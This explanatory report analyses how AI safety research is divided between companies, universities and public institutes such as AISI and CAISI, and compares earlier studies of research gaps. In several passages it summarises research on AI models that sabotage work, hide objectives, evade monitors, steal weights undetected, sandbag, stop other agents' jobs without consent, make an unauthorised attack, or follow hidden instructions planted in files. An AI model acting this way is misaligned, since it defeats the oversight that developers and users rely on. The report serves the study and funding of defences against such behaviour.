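Strauss and colleagues' best-known figures come from a separate search of the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words associated with eight risky uses or effects of AI. For example, "hospital" or "clinician" put a paper in the medical group, and "phishing" or "disinformation" put it under misinformation. They found 67 corporate papers, or 4% of the companies' total, and 217 academic papers, or 6% of the universities' total.

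The percentages for the individual rows below are calculated from the published counts, which are adjusted for authorship.

| Subject | Academic papers | Share of academic total | Corporate papers | Share of corporate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Behavioural effects | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
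| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

The rows add up to slightly more than the totals of 67 and 217, probably because of rounding or because some papers appear in two rows. For medicine, the study gives 57 academic papers in its text but 53 in its table.

Companies and universities differ mainly in a few subjects. Universities devoted about two and a half times as large a share of their papers to medicine as companies did, and almost three times as large a share to misinformation. The two devoted about equal shares to behavioural effects, such as flattery and persuasion. Companies devoted twice as large a share as universities to accuracy, a group that includes made-up facts and coding errors. This fits the commercial motives that Delaney and colleagues described, because a chatbot that invents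 fewer facts is easier to sell.

The shortfall is small in absolute terms. If the companies had covered these subjects at the universities' rate, the five of them would have published about 93 papers instead of 67, a difference of about 26 in just over five years. Both groups neglected some subjects completely. None of the 22 papers on behavioural effects covered addiction to chatbots or relationships people form with them.

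The 4% is a share of all generative AI papers, including those about making models faster or more capable, not a share of safety research. Many of the papers that the search found were not about safety. Only 26% of those on medicine were, and 18% of those on finance. Applying the study's percentages to each row suggests that the search found roughly 114 of the two groups' 693 safety papers, so about one in six dealt with at least one of these subjects. That is still a minority, but the subjects are much less neglected than a reader might conclude from the 4%.

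The keywords miss some relevant papers and include some irrelevant ones. A paper about misdiagnosis that mentioned doctors and patients, but not hospitals or clinicians, could fall outside the medical group. A paper on loneliness among heavy chatbot users could fall outside the behavioural group, whose terms included "addictive", "sycophancy" and "persuasion". The behavioural terms also included "reward hacking", in which a model scores well in training without doing the task properly. This is often a laboratory problem with no user involved. A paper can also mention a hospital without studying any risk to its patients.

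Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk for the neglect of AI in everyday use. Companies may well prefer not to publish evidence that their products mislead or harm people, since it could be used against them in court. But universities do not sell chatbots, and they reached only 6%. Lack of data better explains the academic figure. Outside researchers lack the companies' usage records and mostly have to rely on a few public collections of conversations and reports of accidents. If lack of data is the cause, money alone would not close the gap, because researchers would still need the records.

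The study also leaves out system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and report the results of its safety tests. These include tests of persuasion, so a company could test every new model for persuasion without adding to the count. Unpublished research is missing too. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cite a Financial Times report that the company was slowing its research releases to keep a competitive edge. But publications also fell at Microsoft and several of the universities, so delays in adding papers to the database may explain part of the drop.

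The line between research before and after release is also not always clear. Strauss and colleagues treat testing mainly as research before release. But when they used two language models to classify the testing papers, between 15% and 35% were classified as dealing substantively with AI in use. The study may therefore be counting some corporate work on real-world problems in a category it uses as evidence that companies neglect those problems.

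### Why the studies find different gaps

Delaney and colleagues did not look for medical research, so they could not have found a gap in it. The eight categories used by Strauss and colleagues put deceptive models under alignment, along with everything from reward hacking to making chatbots helpful, which meant a gap in model organisms could not show up. The difference is easiest to see by applying both sets of rules to imaginary company papers.

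| Imaginary paper | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital chatbot gives poorer patients worse advice | Excluded, because it is not about large-scale misuse or accidents | Ethics and bias, and also the medical group |
| A method removes one person's private data from a language model | Excluded, because they count unlearning only for large-scale risks | Privacy and security |
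| A language model trained to deceive still deceives after safety training | Model organisms | Alignment |
| Simulated agents without language models learn to share a fishery | Multi-agent safety, if the search finds it | Probably excluded, because it is not about generative AI |

In the first study, a company that published only the first two papers would appear to do no safety research. A company that published only the last paper would probably not appear in the second study. Neither result would be a mistake, given what each team set out to measure.

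Such differences occur throughout the field. *Whose Safety?* found that almost half of the ethics papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, concerned privacy. At FAccT and AIES, two conferences on AI and society, the ethics papers were spread across governance, participation and accountability. Anyone who applied one pair's definition of "ethics" to the other pair would find a large gap.

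Interactions between AI agents are an exception, because both studies had a category for them and both found little company research. Their agreement is some evidence of a gap, but weaker than it appears, because the studies share some of their data on Anthropic and OpenAI. Each could also easily have missed DeepMind's work with simulated agents, one because of its title keywords and the other because of its focus on generative AI.

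Neither study counts the output of public institutes. Strauss and colleagues' figures for academia cannot be used as a substitute, because universities lack the early access to models and the security clearances that some institutes have. Other researchers have collected some of the material needed for such a count. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws on papers from a list of 35 organisations that includes Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) maps evaluations by developers and third parties, but covers only AI's effects on society.

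The 80 papers could provide the companies' half of the overlap formula, with values descending from 0.39 for human feedback and 0.24 for interpretability to zero. The other half would require sorting an institute's papers from the same period into the same eleven categories. Even then, the formula would show no overlap for an institute's research on how chatbots persuade voters or keep lonely people talking, because none of the eleven categories covers those subjects.

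## Whether the gaps named in 2024 stayed open

When Delaney and colleagues listed neglected subjects in 2024, they also used their analysis of companies' motives to predict which of the smaller categories Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would take up over the next few years and which they would continue to neglect. By late 2026, companies had done research on all four subjects expected to grow. They had also done research on two of the three expected to stay neglected, including a good deal on one of them.

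| Category | Forecast in 2024 | Company research by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model organisms of misalignment | Stay neglected | Grew strongly at Anthropic |
| Multi-agent safety | Stay neglected | Grew a little, mostly with outside researchers |
| Safety by design | Stay neglected | Little sign of any |
| Honest AI | Grow | Grew |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Grow, especially if AI systems began to seek power | Grew, mostly under other names |
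| Unlearning | Grow | Grew, with a shift towards methods used during training |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Grow, if outsiders showed promising results | Grew |

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 count with the same categories, so these scores are based on lists of publications. The most detailed list is Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, which covers only that company. It carried 54 research posts between January 2025 and July 2026, each with a short summary. The main source for DeepMind and OpenAI is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* by Arb Research, a consultancy. The review covers the year to November 2025 and lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI, but does not break down each company's total by subject. It names some of the people working on each subject, and several of them also appear in its lists of company researchers. The scores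 are therefore better supported for Anthropic than for its competitors.

### Models with deliberate faults

Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic might continue its work on model organisms even against its commercial interests, and Anthropic has since expanded it considerably. At least seven of the 54 blog posts describe models that researchers deliberately made faulty, compared with one of the 80 company papers in the 2024 count. Blog posts can be less substantial than papers, so the two shares are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

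Much of this work tests Anthropic's own inspection methods. In March 2025 its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, to study whether auditors could find it. By July they had built AI agents that could uncover hidden goals in such models. In January 2026 they reported that their pre-release checks could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, which is easier than catching subtle sabotage. Two months later they released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, so that other researchers could compare auditing techniques.

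This use may explain why the forecast failed. Delaney and colleagues thought model organisms would teach companies little about making better products, because the models are simpler than the most advanced ones. But a company can use a model with a known fault to test its auditors, much as a hospital can test a radiologist with scans of known tumours. An audit that misses a planted fault would probably miss a similar one that arose by accident, and a company has good reason to want to know that before it decides whether to release a model.

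This growth is almost invisible in conference proceedings. *Whose Safety?* classified 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and put only three under model organisms. It assigned each paper one primary subject, so it may have filed some papers that used deliberately faulty models under interpretability or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Anthropic also uses its blog for notes and early findings that it does not think deserve a full publication. A funder who looked only at conferences could easily conclude that hardly anyone was working on the subject.

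There is much less evidence that DeepMind and OpenAI have followed. The gap has closed at one company, and perhaps only there.

### Teams of agents

Only one of Anthropic's 54 posts is clearly about teams of agents. That post, published in April 2026, reported that teams working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

Two papers from autumn 2026 go further, and both are hard to classify as company or outside research. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) is by two researchers from Harvard and the Constellation Institute and two from Anthropic. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is by an independent researcher, a Stanford researcher and an Anthropic employee, and the first two did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Both papers have outside first authors, so under the 2024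 rules neither would count as company research unless Anthropic's website linked to it. If credit were divided equally among the authors, Anthropic would get half of the first paper and a third of the second.

Srinivasan and colleagues studied why a team of agents can behave less safely than one agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient.

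The two goals conflict, so the agents had to choose which to sacrifice. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Discharging everyone would cost $50,000, and each treatment adds $3,500, so a budget of $100,000 pays for only 14 treatments. A program that kept to the budget would therefore miss at least half of the sepsis cases. Catching 27 of the 28 would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

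The team consisted of eight programmers and a project manager, who split the work into eight parts. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a different task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. Tests of a single agent are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave, and so is a test of a team on only one task.

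Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers kept to their own parts of the project, so they were less likely to test the finished program for harmful results and more likely to ignore or explain away problems they saw. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements in advance.

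Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that serve different people and compete for something those people share. They ran 77 scenarios with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In one group of scenarios, between four and sixteen researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for everyone's jobs. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result even though their agents could message each other, while a single Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64%. As teams grew, many agents did nothing.

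Some failures were easy to fix. In scenarios set in a fully booked clinic, simple instructions, such as booking the patient before ending the call, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% for a single agent handling every caller. But the remedies differed between settings, so the clinic instructions do not fix the failures in the computing budget setting.

In the computing scenarios, OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. This comparison would be a good candidate for independent replication because it favours Anthropic's models, one of its authors works at Anthropic, and Sonnet 5 also judged whether agents had consent.

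The work on teams partly fits Delaney and colleagues' argument that companies have less reason to research a risk when blame for the harm would be unclear. Srinivasan and colleagues ran every team on a single Anthropic model, so if one of those teams harmed someone, it would be fairly clear whose model was at fault. Blame is harder to assign when agents from rival companies interact, so research on those interactions may remain neglected even as companies study their own teams.

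Multi-agent safety is still a small part of the field. Arb Research gave it a new section and listed 12 outputs on theory and 12 on tools. None of the people named for either group appear in Arb's lists of researchers at the three companies, although DeepMind helps fund the work on tools. *Whose Safety?* counted 19 papers on multi-agent safety, or 0.9% of its total.

### Safety by design

The forecast held up best for safety by design. Judging by their summaries, none of Anthropic's 54 posts proposes an alternative to today's kind of AI or a system with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Across the whole field, Arb Research lists five outputs on guaranteed safety in a year and two on "Scientist AI", a proposal for systems that model the world without pursuing their own goals. The people and organisations it names under guaranteed safety are academics, non-profits and Britain's Advanced Research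 and Invention Agency, which already funds this research.

Delaney and colleagues gave another reason to expect this neglect to last. Companies would struggle to abandon deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, because even academics have not developed a well-researched alternative. Each new success with deep learning probably makes abandoning it harder.

A gap can also persist because the research is unpromising. One part of safety by design is agent foundations, the attempt to define ideas such as agency and optimisation mathematically. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was long one of its main proponents, but by 2024 it had moved away because it doubted the work would produce significant results in time. *Whose Safety?* still found 37 papers on agent foundations, almost twice as many as on multi-agent safety, so some researchers evidently disagree. A public funder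 would have to decide who is right before treating the companies' absence as an opportunity.

### The subjects expected to grow

Companies published at least some of their work on honesty. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that models do not always write out their reasoning accurately, which makes the written reasoning less reliable for catching problems. Later that year it tested ways of detecting lies on a varied set of deliberately dishonest models. Across the field, Arb Research lists 17 outputs on monitoring models' written reasoning and 11 on detecting lies. The people it names on these subjects include researchers from all three companies.

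Research on power-seeking was supposed to grow once systems became capable enough for the danger to seem real. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added sections to their frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025, covering misalignment or AI systems that copy themselves. Anthropic also spent six months examining whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the resulting 60-page report, which drew on information from hundreds of people and set out nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

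Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The report's authors largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse all their concerns.

By July 2026 Anthropic had case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. Most of this research uses terms such as "sabotage", "scheming" or "agentic misalignment", so someone who repeated the 2024 search with the old keywords could miss much of it and wrongly conclude that companies had lost interest.

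Anthropic's work on unlearning has concentrated on the training stage. It first tried removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Delaney and colleagues had doubted this approach because a model might infer the missing facts from other text, and removing too much text might make the model less capable in general. Anthropic then developed a way to confine dangerous knowledge to certain parts of a model, which the developer can delete after training. In July 2026 it described a version with modules that the developer can switch on or off. These methods might avoid the problems with filtering because the model can still learn from the surrounding text.

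Arb Research lists 18 outputs on unlearning and names the British and Canadian safety institutes, Microsoft and Google among the funders of this work. So public bodies and companies are funding the same subject, as one would expect if companies entered it on schedule.

### A much larger field

Safety research grew very quickly during the period these predictions covered. At the ten conferences in *Whose Safety?*, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The conferences also grew, but safety's share of all accepted papers still rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. About 85% of the six-year total appeared in 2024 and 2025, and the 2024 mapping stopped in July 2024, so most of these papers came out after it ended.

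Arb Research puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, without specifying what is growing. That is much slower than the growth in the conference papers, which more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Arb's own review grew from about 300 links to about 800 in a year, but partly because the reviewers looked harder. Some of the increase at conferences may also come from researchers who now present similar work as safety research.

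Delaney and colleagues scored 5.5 out of 7 if multi-agent safety counts as half right. But growth is easy to predict in a field growing this fast, and someone who had predicted it in all seven subjects would also have scored 5.5. That person would have been wrong about safety by design, which Delaney and colleagues got right, but right about model organisms, which they got wrong. Their analysis of companies' motives therefore did no better overall than a simple rule, although they had named Anthropic as a possible exception on model organisms.

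### What this means for a public funder

A list of gaps can go out of date before a funder finishes acting on it. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that a developer will start work on a neglected subject. If a funder takes a year to respond to the list and then pays for a three-year project, the chance that no developer has started by the end is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The real rate is unknown and surely differs between subjects.

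It may also rise as AI takes over more of the research. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that autonomous AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which is part of scalable oversight. Delaney and colleagues had noted that companies are especially well placed to use AI this way because they often have better models than they have released. A company might therefore fill a gap within months of deciding to.

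The reason for a gap is a better guide to how long it will last than the number of papers on the subject. Companies had reason to avoid research on model organisms because the results might embarrass them, but one company willing to take that risk was enough to narrow the gap. Safety by design offers little commercial return for years and would require a company to abandon the technology it sells. A long grant is therefore safer for subjects like safety by design. For subjects like model organisms, a funder could make shorter grants and check what companies are doing before renewing them.

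Gaps can also reopen. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, its team working on the supervision of very advanced AI, and Arb Research found no named successor at the end of 2025. If most of the work on a subject happens at one company, a change of management could end that work. A funder might reasonably support a few outside researchers on the subject even when the company is ahead of them.

A public grant can be useful even if companies later work on the same topic. Outside researchers showed that control was worth pursuing, and companies then took it up. If a public grant had paid for that early work, a count of topics two years later would show only the overlap.

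Once companies start researching a subject, their tools can make the remaining gaps easier to fill. Srinivasan and colleagues released magelab, the software they used to run teams of agents, and Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of their scenarios. So far magelab works directly only with Anthropic's agent software, but it includes a template for adding other developers' systems. A public institute could pay to add those systems and then test teams that mix agents from rival companies, which no single company has much reason to do.

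## What public institutes publish

AISI publishes its research plans and regularly reports results, so it is the easiest institute to compare with the companies. CAISI mainly publishes assessments of particular models and guidance on testing. The other institutes' best-documented research is a series of joint tests, from which they learned more about how to measure AI than about how safe it is.

### AISI's research agenda

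The AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its agenda in May 2025, with six areas of risk, two lines of research on measurement and three on solutions. The table pairs each with the closest category from Delaney and colleagues' study of company papers. The pairing is loose because AISI divides much of its work by type of harm, while the study groups papers by technique.

| AISI's area | Subject | Closest company category |
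|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Models' ability to help with or carry out cyberattacks | Safety evaluations |
| Dual-use science | Scientific abilities that people could misuse | Safety evaluations |
| Criminal misuse | Help with crimes such as fraud | Safety evaluations, in part |
| Autonomous systems | Models that escape human control | Safety evaluations, power-seeking tendencies |
| Societal resilience | Effects of AI's spread through the economy and society | None |
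| Human influence | Persuasion, manipulation and emotional attachment | None |
| Science of evaluations | Statistics and experimental methods for testing | Safety evaluations |
| Capabilities post-training | Ways to get a model's best performance in a test | Safety evaluations |
| Safeguard analysis | Attacks on safeguards, and better safeguards | Robustness, unlearning |
| Control | Limits on models that may work against their developer | Controlling untrusted AIs |
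| Alignment | Ways to make very capable systems honest | Enhancing human feedback, honest AI |

Nine of the eleven areas have at least a partial counterpart, and six of those nine fall mainly under safety evaluations. The other two, societal resilience and human influence, concern people who use AI or are affected by it. The societal resilience team, new in 2025, planned to track how businesses and individuals use AI and to model dangers such as overreliance and unstable markets. The human influence team mostly runs experiments with volunteers. In one, a player acting as a detective chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender. The other player may be a human or an AI, and may be lying.

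Companies do some research on AI already in use, but Delaney and colleagues did not count it, so these two blanks are weaker evidence of a gap than they look.

Matching topics also need careful comparison, because two teams can study the same subject very differently. By May 2025 AISI had more than 80 automated tests of hacking ability. It also used expert probing, in which AI and cybersecurity specialists work with a model by hand to see how much they can get from it. Automated tests often underestimate what a skilled attacker could do. For risks from autonomous systems, AISI borrowed fault tree analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries, where engineers start from a disaster and work backwards through the failures that would have to happen first. AISI applied similar reasoning to the risk that a model could copy itself across the internet, and broke the problem into 50 tasks. In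 one, a model has to steal another model's weights (the numbers that define it) while doing a legitimate job and without alerting a second model that is watching.

AISI's control research studies how developers should supervise AI systems inside their own companies, which is an unusual subject for a government body. In 2025, AISI thought developers were using only minimal measures of this kind, so its researchers built imitations of developers' code and infrastructure to test whether a monitoring system catches an AI agent that leaks secrets or sabotages safety research. They released these as ControlArena, which anyone can use. The work complements developers' safety research in a strong sense, because it reduces risk only if developers adopt the results.

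AISI's agenda omits some subjects that companies publish on and gives others only a small part. Interpretability accounts for 19 of the 80 company papers but is not a separate area in the agenda. AISI mentions looking inside models mainly as a way to detect lies and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The agenda does not include safety by design. Multi-agent safety has no team of its own, although several teams planned some work on it, for example on whether AI systems might collude to get past a monitor.

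### A rough count of AISI's output

An agenda shows only what an institute intends to do. Since then, UK AISI has posted 50 items on its public page for tools, findings and news, by this reference's own rough count. The count covers the twelve months to 26 October 2026 and leaves out an undated post, from around the start of that period, on the limitations of current AI.

We excluded 13 posts that mainly announce a partnership, event, grant, plan or change at the institute. AISI's own labels don't reliably identify such posts. For example, we kept one labelled "Organisation" because it investigates why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attempted an unauthorised attack during a test.

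Each of the other 37 posts went into the single best-fitting category, judged by its title and summary. Three kinds of post needed a decision:

- Tests of whether a model misbehaves on its own initiative count as safety evaluations, because Delaney and colleagues' definition includes them.
- General tools and methods for testing AI also count as safety evaluations.
- Research on how AI affects its users or society, or on using AI for defence, counts as outside the scheme.

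| Category | Share of company papers, 2022–24 | AISI posts, 2025–26 | Share of AISI posts | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 38.8% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 23.8% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Robustness | 12.5% | 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Safety evaluations | 11.3% | 24 | 64.9% | 11.3% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3.8% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Honest AI | 3.8% | 2 | 5.4% | 3.8% |
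| Safety by design | 2.5% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Unlearning | 2.5% | 1 | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1.3% | 1 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0% | 3 | 8.1% | 0% |
| Outside the scheme | 0% | 5 | 13.5% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 37 | 100% | 21.5% |

The overlap is therefore about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. It could not have exceeded 0.375, because none of AISI's posts were about human feedback or interpretability, the subjects of 62.5% of the company papers.

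Reclassifying the doubtful cases makes little difference to the overlap. Five of the 24 posts under safety evaluations describe general tools or methods. Moving them outside the scheme leaves the overlap at 0.21, because AISI's share for safety evaluations would still be far larger than the companies'. Another six are about models acting against people's wishes, for example by sabotaging safety research. Moving those to power-seeking raises the overlap to 0.25.

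The age of the company figures matters more, because companies have taken up several of the smaller subjects since July 2024. If companies now devoted 30% of their papers to safety evaluations and 8% to control, and correspondingly less to human feedback and interpretability, the overlap would be 0.48 without any change in AISI's work.

The 37 items are also blog posts rather than papers, and they vary in scope. One summarises a large study of persuasion published in *Science*, while others report on a single new model. The posts also give an incomplete picture of AISI's work. None is about debate or other forms of scalable oversight, although these are central to AISI's alignment agenda, and the count excludes the post announcing 60 alignment grants because it is news. Secrecy probably distorts the count too. Only two posts concern biology, compared with seven that measure models' hacking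 ability, but AISI withholds the details of its work on dual-use science.

Even so, the count is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the mirroring argument. AISI published nothing on the two most common subjects of the companies' papers, and almost two-thirds of its posts were in a category that made up about a ninth of those papers.

The gap-filling view also has little support. In a year, AISI published only one post on the three subjects that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting. Developers also work on AISI's main subject, since they test their own models and report many of the results in system cards instead of papers. AISI's output looks mostly like a second tester's, with some work on control and society.

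### American guidance and Chinese models

CAISI has a different purpose. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it in March:

- supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy
- shaping international conditions in favour of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only the last two are close to any of the company categories, and they concern security more than alignment.

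CAISI's recent assessments reflect these priorities. The models named in NIST's lists of CAISI's work are all Chinese: several from DeepSeek, and GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. CAISI and AISI also jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In late 2024, by contrast, the two institutes published joint tests of unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. American developers could compare their own models with Chinese ones, but they would have an interest in the result. CAISI has no products to sell, but it is not a neutral judge of Chinese AI either, because it has a mandate to promote American AI.

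CAISI's guidance has less to do with competition. In early 2026 it asked for comments on a draft about how to run standard tests of language models so that the results are valid and reproducible. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes this draft. In November CAISI released another draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" here means AI, and uplift is how much AI helps a person with a task beyond what, say, an internet search would. CAISI has also published advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI.

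CAISI may have stopped releasing some of its model assessments, but this guidance shows that it has continued to publish. ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August 2026 why the centre no longer released its reports on how safely certain systems performed. But NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in mid-August, and the draft on uplift appeared more than two weeks after the ABC News story.

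Some of CAISI's output comes through partners. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help government agencies judge the risk of using AI models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISI has also agreed to support the testing of AI that the federal government buys.

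Developers write their own rules for testing, but their competitors have little reason to follow them. A public body can write guidance that many testers share, which makes results from different companies easier to compare. Such guidance complements developers' research even when they already know every technique in it. Its value depends on whether people use it, and testers outside the United States have begun to build on CAISI's draft on benchmarks.

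### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, they changed its mandate and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The United Kingdom coordinates the network.

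In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on CAISI's draft. It is for outside testers who run existing automated tests, and much of its advice is basic. Testers should decide what they want to measure before choosing a test. They should check that the test is not so easy that all the leading models get top marks, and that the model being tested has not seen the questions in training. If another model grades the answers, people should check a sample of its grades.

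The document leaves out most of the harder kinds of testing, including attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of uplift and tests of how a model tends to behave. AISI works extensively on several of these, so its own research goes well beyond what the ten members have agreed on, as one would expect when a specialist works with newcomers.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises shorter guides written by individual members. Singapore's institute explained how to test a complete AI product instead of only the model inside it. Canada's argued that testers should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that would help people build weapons or break safeguards. France's advised testers with little time or money to first identify the decision a test will inform, and to start with something quick. All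 three guides are about how to test AI, and none reports new research on making it safer.

Singapore has also released a free testing toolkit, Moonshot, which does a similar job to AISI's Inspect, so the work of these two public bodies overlaps. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets standards for developers' own tests, which must be reproducible and reflect real conditions.

### One model, three sets of scores

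The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint exercise in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a freely downloadable model from Meta, and reported the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They wanted to compare their methods, so they used public tests that were already too easy to distinguish between the best models.

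On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute first scored the model at 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for Britain's and 96.4% for America's. The teams reviewed each other's code and the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

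Scores differed more on a reading test that included questions with no answer. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's simpler instructions and 73.3 with Britain's.

This exercise was informative because nobody knew beforehand whether the scores would agree, even though it looks as redundant as the repeated chemistry quiz described earlier. It also complicates the case for a second tester. If careful teams with the same aim can differ by nine points because of their instructions, a similar difference between an institute and a developer does not necessarily mean the developer was lenient. The two would have to compare code and transcripts, as the three institutes did, before concluding that it was.

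The American team also tested the model's general knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institutes concluded that they should involve more native speakers, and this conclusion shaped the next exercise.

### Safety in ten languages

In 2025 nine members, not including the United States, tested whether models' safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which Singapore's institute led. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone can download, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The report calls the models Model A and Model B without revealing which is which.

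The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Another model, and then people who knew the language, judged whether each answer was acceptable.

Human evaluators judged an average of 85.1% of Model A's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of Model B's. The rates for other languages were generally slightly lower than for English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

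The judging model disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, including English, they disagreed on 5% or less. The judging model often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. For instance, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model being tested mentioned legal and ethical issues but also explained what sort of hair the test needed. The judging model accepted this answer, but the human judge did not.

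Canada's team translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs applying to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Even when translated well, some prompts described misuse in one place but not the other. A developer could hire native speakers to handle this, but a network of governments already has people who know both the language and the local law.

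Vij and colleagues acknowledge that developers may already know about some of these weaknesses, but argue that the detailed comments on answers in ten languages are still useful to them. This modest claim is believable, especially for a language such as Telugu, in which one answer was so garbled that the annotators struggled to translate it.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, moved from testing chatbots to testing agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two parts. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on hacking.

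The first part covered English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, with 156 tasks in each. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The institutes tested a large closed model and a smaller open one, again without naming them. The large model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the small one passed 14% to 35%. English had only a slight advantage overall, and in some kinds of task it had none.

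These rates are much lower than those for chatbots, but they reflect more than safety. An agent failed a task if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it could not use the tools. It could therefore score badly without doing anything dangerous. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The samples were also small. By a standard calculation, a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

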